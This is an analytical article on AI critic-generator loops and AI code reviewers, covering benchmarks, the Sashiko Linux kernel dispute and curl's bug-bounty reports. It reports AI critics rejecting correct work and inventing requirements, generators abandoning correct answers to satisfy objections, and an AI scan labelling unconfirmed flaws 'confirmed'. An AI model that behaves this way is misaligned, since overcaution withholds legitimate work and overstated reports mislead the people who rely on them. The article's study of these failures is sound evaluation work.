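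The researchers ran 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 edits, the average model had lost or corrupted half of the content. The three best did better:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 4 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 89.3% | 71.5% |

The damage typically came from a few serious errors rather than many trivial ones, which makes it easy to overlook. Early scores also predicted later ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits but finished at 48% and 64%, respectively.

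This test had no critic, and the edits were large reorganisations. A revision that changes one sentence should do much less harm. But if a generator rewrites the whole document in response to each objection, every round puts all the text at risk, including the parts the critic approved.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the generator to the disputed passage, but tools alone may not achieve this. When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code, the results got worse by an average of 6 points. The models still tended to write out whole files instead of using code to make precise changes.

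Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving the code without loss. This is reassuring about accidental damage when a generator reorganises a program, but it doesn't show that several rounds of criticism make a program more correct or more secure, because the test measured only whether the original code survived.

### Loops that never settle

Ming and colleagues also let their always-objecting critic continue for four rounds. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B rose and fell between rounds, and one of the most common patterns was right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The generator dropped its correct answer after the first objection, then returned to it when the critic objected to the replacement. In that pattern, whether the final answer is correct depends on whether the loop stops after an odd or an even number of rounds. o4-mini was much steadier, and none of its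 most common patterns alternated like this.

A steady overall score can hide the same movement. In the earlier example of the eager critic, the loop settles at about 86% accuracy. If the critic's rates stay constant, each further round on a 100-claim report still repairs 8 or 9 claims and damages 8 or 9 others, so the text keeps changing even though the number of correct claims stays the same.

Matters of taste can cause an endless loop even when the critic makes no factual error. The critic in one round finds a paragraph too long, the generator cuts it, and the critic in the next round finds it short on detail. Both comments are plausible, but no version satisfies both.

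A limit on rounds is the crudest protection. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a short, fixed chain when the critic's approval is a matter of judgment, and an open loop only when a test or similar check determines when to stop. It asserts that pipelines in production usually settle within one or two critiques, but gives no data. A program can also compare each revision with all the earlier ones and stop the loop if it matches one. This catches the exact repetition in Ming and colleagues' test, but not a paragraph that is repeatedly lengthened and shortened with different wording each time.

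### Keep every version

If revision can make work worse, the last version is not necessarily the best. The developer of Anthropic's web-design harness ran between 5 and 15 rounds for each page. The evaluator's scores generally rose before levelling off, and later versions tended to be better overall, but the developer regularly preferred a version from the middle rounds. The pages also grew more complicated from round to round as the generator responded to criticism with more ambitious designs.

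Stopping early would not have solved this. When the prompt was a website for a Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished but predictable dark page. In the tenth, the generator discarded that page and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. The developer hadn't seen a model make that kind of creative leap in a single pass before. A limit of nine rounds would have ruled out the gallery, but in another run the tenth round might replace a good page with a worse one. Saving every version and choosing at the end avoids both problems and takes almost no storage.

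*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) describes a program that searched for the best way to set up a prediction model, with Llama 3.1 8B as the critic guiding each new attempt. The first attempt scored 0.930 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In every round the critic noted how well the method behind that attempt had done, yet it kept recommending worse set-ups, and the last scored 0.651. The final result was still 0.930 because the program had kept the best attempt so far. If it had kept only the latest attempt, the result would have been 0.651. The paper presents this single run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a critic gives such bad advice.

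Saving earlier versions helps only if there is a good way to choose among them. That program compared measured scores. If the critic that raised a false objection also makes the final choice, it will probably prefer the version that was changed to satisfy it. A perfect chooser would have the advantage that Huang and colleagues found in the earlier experiments, where checking against the true answer kept right answers from being replaced. Ordinary tests offer less protection, and they can't distinguish the two versions of `average`, because both pass.

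Saving each change separately also helps. A single revision may correct one claim and introduce an error in another, and someone who can choose only between whole versions has to accept the error to keep the correction. If the generator handles one objection at a time and records what it changed, a person or program can undo the changes made in response to a false objection and keep the rest.

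## How often are AI reviewers right in real use?

Published figures for the share of an AI code reviewer's comments that are correct range from under 4% to over 99%. Both extremes come from GPT-5.2 on two versions of the same benchmark. They differ mostly because the researchers used different definitions of a correct comment, so none of these figures means much without its definition.

### One known bug per change

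The low figure comes from the first version of *CR-Bench*, which Pereira and colleagues published in March 2026. They took bugs that people had reported and fixed in open-source Python projects and traced each to the pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that introduced it. The checked part of the benchmark has 174 pull requests, each with one known bug. GPT-5.2 reviewed them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted GPT-5.2's comments into hits on the known bug, valid suggestions about something else, and noise.

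GPT-5.2 found the known bug in 27.0% of the pull requests, and its precision was 3.56%. Only comments that identified the known bug counted as correct, so correctly reporting a second bug lowered precision as much as inventing one. When other valid suggestions also counted, 83.6% of the same comments were useful.

The results imply that GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,320 comments, or seven to eight per pull request. A reviewer that wrote that many comments, found all 174 bugs and made no false statements would still have a precision of 13%.

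The 3.56% means that about 27 of every 28 comments in the experiment were about something other than the one bug in the answer key. Atlas' *AI Code Review in 2026*, a web summary of other people's research, says these comments "were not real issues", which the experiment doesn't show.

The 83.6% has the opposite weakness, because it depends on a judge that can't check most of what it approves. Pereira and colleagues print the judge's instructions in the second version of the benchmark, from November 2026. The judge gets a description of the known bug, a list of the files changed in the fix, and the comment, but not the code under review. It can tell whether a comment matches the known bug, but it has to guess whether any other comment is true. The instructions also reserve the label "noise" for comments that are really annoying or unhelpful.

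Three models judged the same comments, with these results for reviews written in a single pass:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: known bugs found | 26.4% | 31.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2: comments useful | 81.7% | 99.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini: known bugs found | 21.3% | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini: comments useful | 74.8% | 95.5% | 36.6% |

The judges roughly agree on how many bugs each reviewer found, because they have an answer to compare with, but they differ by 59 points on whether GPT-5-mini's comments were useful. The detection figures are therefore much more trustworthy than the usefulness figures.

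The two versions also have opposite results on whether a reviewer should take a second look. In March, GPT-5.2's useful share fell from 83.6% to 66.1% when it had to search its own review for missed bugs. In November, it rose from 81.7% to 89.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge both times, so a change of judge can't explain the reversal. I would not rely on either result to design a pipeline.

The best systems in the November version found about a third of the known bugs and did better on the serious ones. With a second look, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones.

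### What human reviewers had flagged

A benchmark can also use human reviewers' comments as its answer key. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests with at least two substantive human comments each, and tested eight models on 100 of them. GPT-5.2 labeled each model's comments "confirmed" if they raised the same issue as a human comment, "plausible" if they were factually correct but no human had raised them, and "fabricated" if they referred to code the model hadn't seen or contained a false statement.

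Five of the eight models did as follows. The fabricated share is an average over three amounts of context:

| Model | Human-flagged issues found (changed lines only) | Comments fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 19.3% |

(The abstract puts the lowest detection rate at 15%, but the lowest in the results is 21%.)

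The "plausible" label matters because human reviewers don't write down everything that is wrong with a change. They run out of time, or stop once they have found enough to send it back. Counting every comment without a human counterpart as false would have penalised the models for finding problems that people had missed. Using Kumar's labels, GPT-5.2 judged about 77% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's comments to be at least factually correct. Kumar checked 30 of GPT-5.2's labels against the written criteria and agreed with 83% of them.

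Two features of the test probably made the models look worse. The prompt called for four to six issues per pull request, which acts as a mild quota. And the models received only about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), although the median pull request in the collection added 158 lines and changed six files. The program left out any file that didn't fit, so some models may never have received the lines that a human reviewer objected to.

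Within that limit, all eight models had a lower overall score with the fullest context than with the changed lines and a short summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.190 to 0.122. Kumar concludes that models struggle to focus on the changed lines when these are surrounded by other code. That may be right, but the fullest version was only 500 tokens longer, so the result is weak evidence of how a reviewer would perform if it could search the whole project itself.

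### Whether the change went in

Some studies look at what developers did after a review rather than at what the comments said. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) analyzes 3,109 pull requests written by coding agents, drawn from a public collection. Its best-known finding about noise is based on 98 of them. The paper's abstract and many summaries describe it as a study of 19,450 pull requests, but 19,450 is the number of review comments in the collection.

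Among pull requests that received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, developers merged (accepted into the project) 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI agents and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. This difference can't show that the AI comments were worse, because reviewers weren't assigned at random. A pull request that no person commented on may have been one that nobody wanted.

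Measuring reviewers by merge rate can lower their scores for correct objections. If a critic correctly reports that a change has a fatal flaw and the author abandons the change, the pull request counts as a failure.

Chowdhury and Ferdous then looked at the 98 closed pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed. They searched the comments for keywords on topics such as crashes, security, architecture and performance, checked the matches by hand, and defined "signal" as the share of comments that matched. Signal was 30% or less in 59 of the 98 pull requests, and 12 of the 13 agents averaged below 60%.

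This measures what a comment is about, not whether it is true, so a correct comment about a misleading variable name could count as noise and a mistaken warning about a crash could count as signal. Most of these pull requests had only a handful of comments, and one with a single comment can score only 0% or 100%. The researchers blame low signal for the abandoned changes, but they didn't measure signal in the 127 that developers merged after AI-only review. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the abandoned ones had noisier reviews.

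Companies that sell AI reviewers have an interest in the results, and they publish more flattering numbers. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a 2025 report by Qodo, which makes a review tool, based on a survey of 609 developers. According to Qodo, 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is switched on. People might have stayed silent because the tool had caught everything, or because they had stopped looking. Atlas describes another vendor that claimed to find 82% of bugs in its own test, while a later test on the same projects found 45%. The Atlas page is a second-hand source and misreads *CR-Bench*, so the exact numbers need checking.

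### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

The most detailed public argument about an AI reviewer concerns Sashiko, which reviews patches (proposed changes) to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced the tool on the kernel's main mailing list in March. Sashiko used Gemini 3.1 Pro to review every patch sent to that list and several others. Google, Gushchin's employer, paid for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

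Sashiko checks each patch in seven passes, covering areas such as memory management, locking and security. Later stages merge duplicate concerns, compare the rest with ones it has already dismissed, and try to filter out the false positives that repeated checks tend to add.

Sashiko's developers claim in the project's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, that it found 53.6% of the bugs in a test built from the latest 1,000 kernel commits (recorded changes) marked as fixing an earlier bug. They didn't filter the set, so it includes bugs that are very hard to see by reading code. They also claim that the false-positive rate is "well within 20% range", with most of those cases in a grey zone.

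The first claim deserves more confidence than the second because it is a count on a defined set of bugs, and the project supplies a benchmarking tool for testing against known bugs. The second comes from "limited manual reviews", and the documentation doesn't specify how many reviews there were, who read them, or whether the 20% refers to comments or to whole reviews.

The developers add that Sashiko is in some sense already above human level because human reviewers had missed every bug in the test, but a test made up only of those bugs can't show this. People would score zero on it however good they were. Suppose a set of patches has 100 bugs, and human reviewers catch 60 of them. If Sashiko finds 21 of the 40 they missed (about half) but only 18 of the 60 they caught (30%), it finds 39 in total. People would still be the better reviewers, although the two together would catch 81.

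Sashiko found roughly 536 real bugs that human reviewers had missed. An answer key made from human review comments would probably contain few of them, so a careless scorer using it would count most of these findings as false alarms.

### Two maintainers, opposite numbers

Kernel maintainers, who decide which patches go in, disagree sharply about Sashiko's false alarms. Gushchin had written that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or raised too many low-value issues. Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, replied to the announcement the next day in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*. He had seen Sashiko get quite a bit wrong and found it much noisier than a related set of prompts run through Claude. He thought it was too early to send its reviews out by email, though he was about to fix bugs it had found in his own patches.

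In May, Kozlowski (2026) objected in *Stop false review statements* that Sashiko had given a patch a "Reviewed-by" tag, which in kernel practice is a person's statement that a patch is sound. He wrote that roughly 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true positives, and that he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones.

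Neither man published a count. They look after different code, and precision depends on how many faults there are to find, but this probably doesn't fully explain the gap between their estimates. If 85% of objections are right in Roeck's experience and 85% are false in Kozlowski's, the ratio of right to false objections is about 32 times higher for Roeck. If Sashiko's detection rate and false-objection rate were the same for both men, the odds that an item was faulty would also have to be about 32 times higher in Roeck's area. For example, 50% of the items there would be faulty, compared with 3% of Kozlowski's.

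More likely, Sashiko is also worse at some kinds of code, or the two men mean different things by "false positive". Gushchin noted that the tool had good instructions for some parts of the kernel but not others. A borderline comment, such as one about a real but very improbable failure, could be a true positive to one maintainer and useless to another.

In the same thread, Laurent Pinchart thought that bots create a different kind of burden from weak human reviewers. New reviewers also make pointless comments, but they improve, so the time spent answering them is eventually worthwhile. A bot produces far more reviews and doesn't learn from the replies. Pinchart strongly opposed forcing authors to act on automated reviews.

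### Counting reviews or counting comments

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) reports that Andrew Morton, who wants to make Sashiko a mandatory part of memory-management work, put its hit rate on actual bugs at about 60%. Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews that contained a real bug, and that the share of individual comments that identified one would be lower.

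Data from Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft but did the analysis in a personal capacity, give some idea of how much the distinction matters. He extracted 466 findings from 204 Sashiko reviews of memory-management patches. At that rate, 100 reviews would have about 228 findings. If 60 of those reviews contain at least one real bug, then at least 60 findings (26%) are right. The other 40 reviews have at least one false finding each, so at most 188 findings (82%) are right.

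A 60% hit rate per review could therefore mean anything from 26% to 82% per comment. If every finding had the same independent chance of being right, that chance would be about 33%. Stoakes's objection is fair, and the real figure could be far from Morton's. Someone would have to check the findings individually, which Exelbierd didn't attempt.

A maintainer deciding whether to open a review needs to know how often reviews contain something worth finding, while the person who has to answer each comment needs the rate per comment.

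### True comments about old bugs

What Exelbierd did measure was whether Sashiko's findings concerned the patch. The tool reads the surrounding code as well as the changed lines, so it can find bugs that were there already. He searched the findings for telltale phrases such as "not introduced by this patch":

| Subject of the finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The patch itself | 72% |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% |
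| A bug that was there before | 9% |
| Unclear | 8% |

Most reviews (81%) mentioned no old bugs. In the other 19%, old bugs took up 28% of the text on average, and more than three quarters in a few. In those few cases, an author who sent in a small fix gets a report mostly about somebody else's mistake and is implicitly expected to respond.

The 9% may be too low because the search depends on Sashiko's wording. If Sashiko wrongly attributed an old bug to the patch, the search would probably count that finding as one about the patch.

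Exelbierd also tested whether reviews repeatedly reported the same old bugs. Across 16 parts of the kernel, he found only one pair of closely matching findings, and both came from similar patches by the same author.

A true comment about a bug that predates the patch is usually not a valid reason to hold up the patch, because rejecting the patch would leave the bug in place. Researchers need to count whether a comment is true separately from whether it justifies holding up the patch. Otherwise, the same comment can count as a success in one study and a false positive in another.

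Suppose an AI reviewer comments on a change to an online shop: "This crashes if the customer has no address." It is true, but the crash was there before the change, and the human reviewer didn't mention it. The measures above would treat it very differently:

| Measure | How the comment counts |
|---|---|
| Precision in the first *CR-Bench* (Pereira and colleagues) | Wrong, because it isn't the known bug |
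| Usefulness in the same benchmark | Right, if the judge finds it believable |
| Kumar's labels | Plausible, so neither confirmed nor fabricated |
| Chowdhury and Ferdous's signal | Signal, because it concerns a crash |
| Acceptance by the developer | Depends on whether the author fixes it now |

### Why acceptance is a poor substitute for correctness

Acceptance is a popular measure because a program can count how many comments led to a change, or how many a developer marked as resolved, without anyone having to work out who was right.

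The results vary widely. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a large study in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI agents. But developers resolved most of the comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected. The tools and projects may differ, and the measures also differ, since a developer can resolve a comment without changing any code.

The kernel dispute shows how the acceptance rate can change even when the comments are no more or less accurate. Kozlowski wrote that he had stopped reading Sashiko's reviews completely, so from then on even a perfect comment on one of his patches would have counted as ignored. If Morton makes the reviews mandatory, patch authors will have to respond, and the acceptance rate will probably rise.

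Developers also accept wrong comments, because adding a needless check is often quicker than arguing against it, especially when the change can't be merged until the discussion is closed. They also decline correct comments because the bug is old, the fix belongs in a later patch, or the failure is too unlikely to matter.

Acceptance rate is even weaker evidence of accuracy when an AI agent wrote the code, because a generator that agrees with everything will accept every comment, including the wrong ones. The rate is still worth recording, since a comment that nobody acts on has no effect on the code. But it can't be used to judge accuracy until someone has checked a sample of both the accepted and the rejected comments.

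### Are human reviewers any better?

These studies don't settle how often AI reviewers are right in real use. Kumar estimates that the models trail people by 20 to 40 percentage points, but he had no human reviewers to compare them with. He assumes, based on a 2013 study of code review, that a second person would catch 50–70% of the issues the first reviewers raised. That assumption needs testing, because two people reviewing the same change may well notice different things.

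Like Sashiko's test, *CR-Bench* is biased in favour of the models. Its bugs were in code that projects had already accepted, so human reviewers had let all of them through. A fair comparison would give people and models the same changes, with an answer key that neither group had written.

False alarms are even harder to compare. Measuring how often a reviewer objects to correct code requires code that is known to be correct, and the absence of a bug report doesn't prove that. Gushchin asked the kernel developers for help and suggested a vetted set of "officially perfect commits", but Stoakes wasn't sure that the kernel had any.

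## What evidence should an objection carry?

An objection is much easier to judge if it includes something a person or another program can check. Suppose a generator claims that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards. Its proof is that it tried 0 to 39 and got a prime each time. One critic replies, "Forty examples don't prove it for every number." Another replies, "It fails at $n = 40$, where the result is 1,681 = 41 × 41." Both objections are right, but they make different claims and need different support.

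### "This is false" and "this has not been shown"

A critic who says that the formula fails has to give a value for which it fails. Given $n = 40$, anyone with a calculator can confirm the objection in seconds. Without a specific value, "this formula doesn't always work" would be a guess, even though it is true.

The critic who says that forty examples aren't a proof doesn't need a counterexample. That objection would be right even if the formula did give primes forever, because the generator offered a proof and the proof has a gap. The generator had the burden of proof, as does the author of a sourced report. If a sentence in the report gives a figure without a source, the critic can ask for a source without knowing the true figure.

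A false claim has to change, but an unsupported one may only need a source or a missing step, which the generator should look for before it changes the claim. A generator that treats "no source" as "wrong" may delete a true sentence. Giving the critic a separate label for claims it can't confirm therefore helps, although GPT-5.4 hardly ever used such a label when it checked geometry derivations.

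A critic should limit how much proof it demands. It can object to any program on the grounds that nobody has shown it works on every possible input, which is nearly always true but seldom useful. The generator should have to prove only what the task requires and what the team has agreed on. The critic should quote the claim that lacks support and say what evidence would be enough, as in "The report says that the drug halves the death rate, so please cite the trial." An objection like "This needs more evidence" gives the generator nothing specific to do, and the critic can repeat it after every revision because it fits any draft.

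*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) puts the whole burden of proof on the side that makes the claim. A person questions a model about one fixed claim, and each check that the claim passes adds to the evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to rely on a claim, but running out of rounds is a poor reason to rewrite the claim, because nobody has found an error in it.

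### Matching the evidence to the claim

Different objections need different evidence, and the critic can only produce it with the right access:

| The critic claims that | Evidence | Access the critic needs | What the evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code gives a wrong result | A failing test, or an input with the actual and expected output | A way to run the whole system | That the expected output is what the task requires |
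| The work breaks a requirement | The exact clause and the part that breaks it | The full task and any agreed rules | That the critic has understood the clause |
| The report misuses a source | The quoted passage, next to the report's claim | The source itself | That the source is right, or that no other passage changes its meaning |
| A fact is wrong | A dated source with the correct fact | Search and today's date | That the source is right, or is about the same thing |
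| A theorem is false | A counterexample | The exact statement | Which step of the proof went wrong |
| A proof doesn't work | The first invalid step | The whole proof | That the theorem is false |
| A formal proof fails | The error from a proof checker | The checker and the formal version | Whether the idea is wrong or only its translation |

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a precise formal language. Its result is the most reliable evidence in the table, but only about the formal version of a claim. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formal theorem may not match the original claim in ordinary language, so a proof can pass the checker without proving that claim.

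For code, Jin and Chen suggest requiring critics to cite the exact clause that the program violates and give a concrete input and output. This is meant to prevent broad claims of a logic error and objections based on invented requirements, the two most common reasons for false rejection in their data. They also suggest prompts that separate possible risks from confirmed violations. These are meant to prevent false claims of a boundary error, which a critic may make just because such errors are common in real code. They didn't test either suggestion, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

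An input and an output may still not be enough evidence if the critic tests a function by itself. A critic can prove that the two-line `average` function from earlier crashes on an empty list by running it, but the shop's program never sends it an empty basket. A critic with access to the whole program could have tried to place an order with an empty basket and seen the program reject it before calling `average`. The evaluator in Anthropic's harness had this kind of access.

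For a report, the critic must likewise open the cited source. With only the report, it can detect a missing citation or a contradiction between sentences, but any objection about whether a citation supports its claim is a guess.

### Critics with tools, and checkers that aren't models

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a model's self-criticism improves when the model can use tools. For a factual question, the model wrote search queries, read short extracts from the pages it found, and then wrote a critique and a new answer. For a maths problem, it wrote a program, and a Python interpreter returned the result or an error message. The model had up to three rounds of correction on factual questions and four on maths problems.

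Most of the improvement on factual questions came from search. Across three sets of questions, ChatGPT's average score (a measure of overlap with the right answer, out of 100) rose by 7.7 points with search and by 2.3 without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and almost none without it.

The interpreter helped less. ChatGPT's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with it and to 77.0% without it. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 80.7% even with the interpreter. A likely reason is that a search engine can supply a missing fact, while an interpreter shows only what a program does, not what it should do. A program that adds two numbers it should subtract runs without an error and prints the wrong answer.

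In a third experiment, ChatGPT rewrote text to make it less toxic, guided by scores from Perspective, an automated rater. The share of prompts on which it produced something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the scores and rose to 22.3% without them. But Perspective also graded the final texts, so the experiment shows that ChatGPT could improve its Perspective scores and leaves open whether people would have found the texts less offensive.

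Research on planning took the idea further and replaced the critic with an ordinary program. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it had to give each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points matched.
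- In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to move blocks into a given arrangement.
- Mystery Blocksworld was the same puzzle with the actions and objects renamed.

A short program can check an answer to any of these with complete reliability. These are the shares of problems solved, with up to 15 rounds in every column after the first:

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Program replies only "wrong" | Program names the first error | No feedback, new attempts until the program accepts one |
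|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 did worst as a critic on the tasks where it rejected nearly every answer. It rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, compared with 21% of correct answers in the Game of 24 and 15% in Blocksworld. The loop then discarded correct answers and continued until it timed out on worse ones.

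These gains are more realistic than those from experiments in which a program compares each answer with the true one. The checker for a block-moving plan tests whether each move is legal and whether the blocks end up in the right place, so it works even on problems that nobody has solved. A pipeline can use such a checker on real work, wherever one exists.

GPT-4's critiques also show that a specific objection can be unfounded. Many of its comments on colourings were about links that the network didn't have. An objection that points 1 and 3 are linked and both red looks like the evidence a critic should provide. It is more useful than "the colouring is wrong" because a program can look up the link and dismiss the objection if the link doesn't exist, but someone has to build that check into the pipeline. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes produced evidence against its own objection. When every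 expression it saw was correct, it calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism mattered little, since in most of these tasks GPT-4 did about as well when it just tried again until the checker accepted an answer. Blocksworld looks like an exception, because naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, reports a similar result on only 50 problems, with a success rate of 74% when the checker gave only a verdict and 86% when it also named the first error. So evidence can settle whether an objection is right, and it may also help the generator fix the error, at least on some tasks.

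GPT-4 is out of date, and current models would surely solve and check more of these puzzles. The checkers are still reliable, because a program that tests every link in a network gives the same answer for a given colouring whichever model produced it.

### Testing the critic's own fix

Critics often propose a fix along with the objection, and Jin and Chen found a use for it. When a model rejected a program and offered a corrected version, their filter ran both versions. It used the benchmark's reference tests together with extra tests that GPT-4o had written from the task description. There were four main outcomes, illustrated here with invented examples based on the function that adds the numbers from 1 to N:

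| Program under review | Critic's fix | Test results | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(n+1)`, correct | `range(1, n+1)` | Both pass, with the same outputs | Accepts the program, because the fix changes nothing |
| `range(n+1)`, correct | `range(n)` | The program passes and the fix fails | Accepts the program, because the fix would break it |
| `range(n)`, wrong | `range(n+1)` | The program fails and the fix passes | Keeps the rejection |
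| `range(n)`, wrong | `range(n-1)` | Both fail | Goes back to the reference tests and asks the critic again |

In the last case, the extra tests may be wrong, because GPT-4o may have tested for something the task didn't require. The filter therefore drops those tests and gives the critic up to two more rounds, showing it the tests that failed. If the case is still unresolved, the rejection stands.

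Across the five models whose over-correction Jin and Chen had measured, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. If 90% of the programs were correct, that drop would raise the share of its rejections that are right from about 19% to 55%.

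The downside was a few more accepted bugs. On HumanEval, the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o and from 1.9% to 3.1% for Sonnet 4.5, with similar rises for Llama and Mistral. It fell from 7.8% to 6.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the filter can't have caused that drop because it can only overturn rejections, not catch bugs the critic has passed. The drop more likely came from variation between runs.

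Most of the improvement probably came from the reference tests. Correct benchmark programs pass those tests by design, so a filter that used only them would clear every correct program for which the critic supplied a runnable fix. The remaining false rejections presumably came from the extra tests or from reviews with no runnable fix. A team with tests that good hardly needs the filter, because it can run them on the generator's program before any critic reviews it. A team without them has to rely on model-written tests and should expect a smaller gain.

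Jin and Chen saw only a hint of this on QuixBugs, where the reference tests are often shallow. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by 2.5 percentage points for four of the five models, which is just one program in 40.

Comparing the program with the critic's fix can still be useful when nobody knows the right outputs. If both give the same output on every input tried, the objection probably isn't about a wrong result. If they differ on some input, the vague disagreement becomes a specific question about that input. The loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N and the formula that could replace it give different answers for −5, so somebody has to decide what `sum(-5)` should return, or that it doesn't matter.

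An objection can be valid even if acting on it leaves the program's outputs unchanged. For example, the fix might make the program a hundred times faster or close a security hole that the tests don't cover. The filter suits objections about results, which is what the critics in this experiment had to judge.

### Security reports to curl

The curl project shows what happens when people can object without evidence. Curl is a program for transferring data over the internet that much other software relies on. In 2019, the project began paying for reports of security flaws. It stopped paying at the end of January 2026, and Stenberg (2026) described the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting".

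In earlier years, somewhat more than 15% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. From 2025, according to Stenberg, the rate was below 5%. He blamed "AI slop" and reports that looked respectable but whose authors had apparently been misled by an AI system.

Each bad report was a burden because the maintainers had to disprove a claim that the reporter should have had to prove. A reporter could claim in a minute that a certain input lets an attacker take over the program. If the report contained no such input, the maintainers had to work out whether one could exist, and showing that no attack is possible usually takes far longer than showing that one is. Stenberg wrote that false reports sometimes took a long time to debunk. A critic in an agent pipeline can create the same work for its generator, or for the person who supervises them both, by objecting without evidence.

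*curl Removes Bug Bounties* (2026) cites a news report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, so AI assistance wasn't itself the problem. The complaint was also out of date within a few months. By April he was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the slop had gone, and he later dated the change to around March 2026. In May, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that the volume of reports was four to five times that of 2024 and their quality was higher than ever.

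The turnaround can't be confidently credited to better evidence, because the models also improved and the cash reward that had attracted careless reporters was gone. Stenberg described the new reports as detailed and long, but that doesn't make them reproducible. Although the reports were better, more than one arrived each day, and he said he was working more than ever.

The best comparison of a critic's confidence with the facts came that same month, when the project received a scan of its code by Claude Mythos. Anthropic was withholding this model from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label that Stenberg doubted. His team examined them and found only one vulnerability, which was low-impact, according to anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026). The other findings were false positives and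 a small bug that did not affect security.

A yield of one in five is respectable for code that so many people have already searched, but the critic's certainty shouldn't be enough to call a flaw "confirmed". A maintainer needs to know who confirmed the flaw, on which version, and how. A command or file that triggers the fault is especially useful, because the maintainer can run it before reading the argument. A test that fails until the fault is fixed is even better, because the project can keep it.

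Even when a working demonstration confirms what a reporter observed, people may still dispute whether it amounts to a vulnerability. The demonstration may prove that a certain file crashes the program without showing that an attacker could get such a file to it. Or the program may behave as the reporter describes, but the manual may warn users about that behavior.

### When a test is wrong, or no test will do

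A failing test can look like proof of a bug even when it is based on the critic's misunderstanding. For example, a critic might object that `range(n+1)` runs one step too far and write a test that expects `sum(3)` to return 3. The test's failure shows that the function returns 6, but not that it should return 3. The correct value depends on the task, and the test only records the critic's opinion of it.

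A simple defence is to make the critic quote the words in the task that justify each expected value. If it quotes "the sum of the numbers from 1 to N", a wrong expected value for N = 3 is easy to spot, because 1 + 2 + 3 is 6. A fix that passes the critic's own test is weak evidence, since the fix and the test may come from the same misreading. Another model's tests are somewhat more independent, but that model has blind spots too. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to write the extra tests for all five critics in their filter, including GPT-4o itself, and acknowledge that its tendencies may have affected every result.

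Some tests check a relationship that must always hold, so they don't need expected values. For the summing function, `sum(n)` minus `sum(n-1)` must equal `n` for every positive whole number. The faulty version with `range(n)` fails this test because `sum(3)` is 3 and `sum(2)` is 1, a difference of 2 instead of 3. However, a function that always returned 10 too many would pass.

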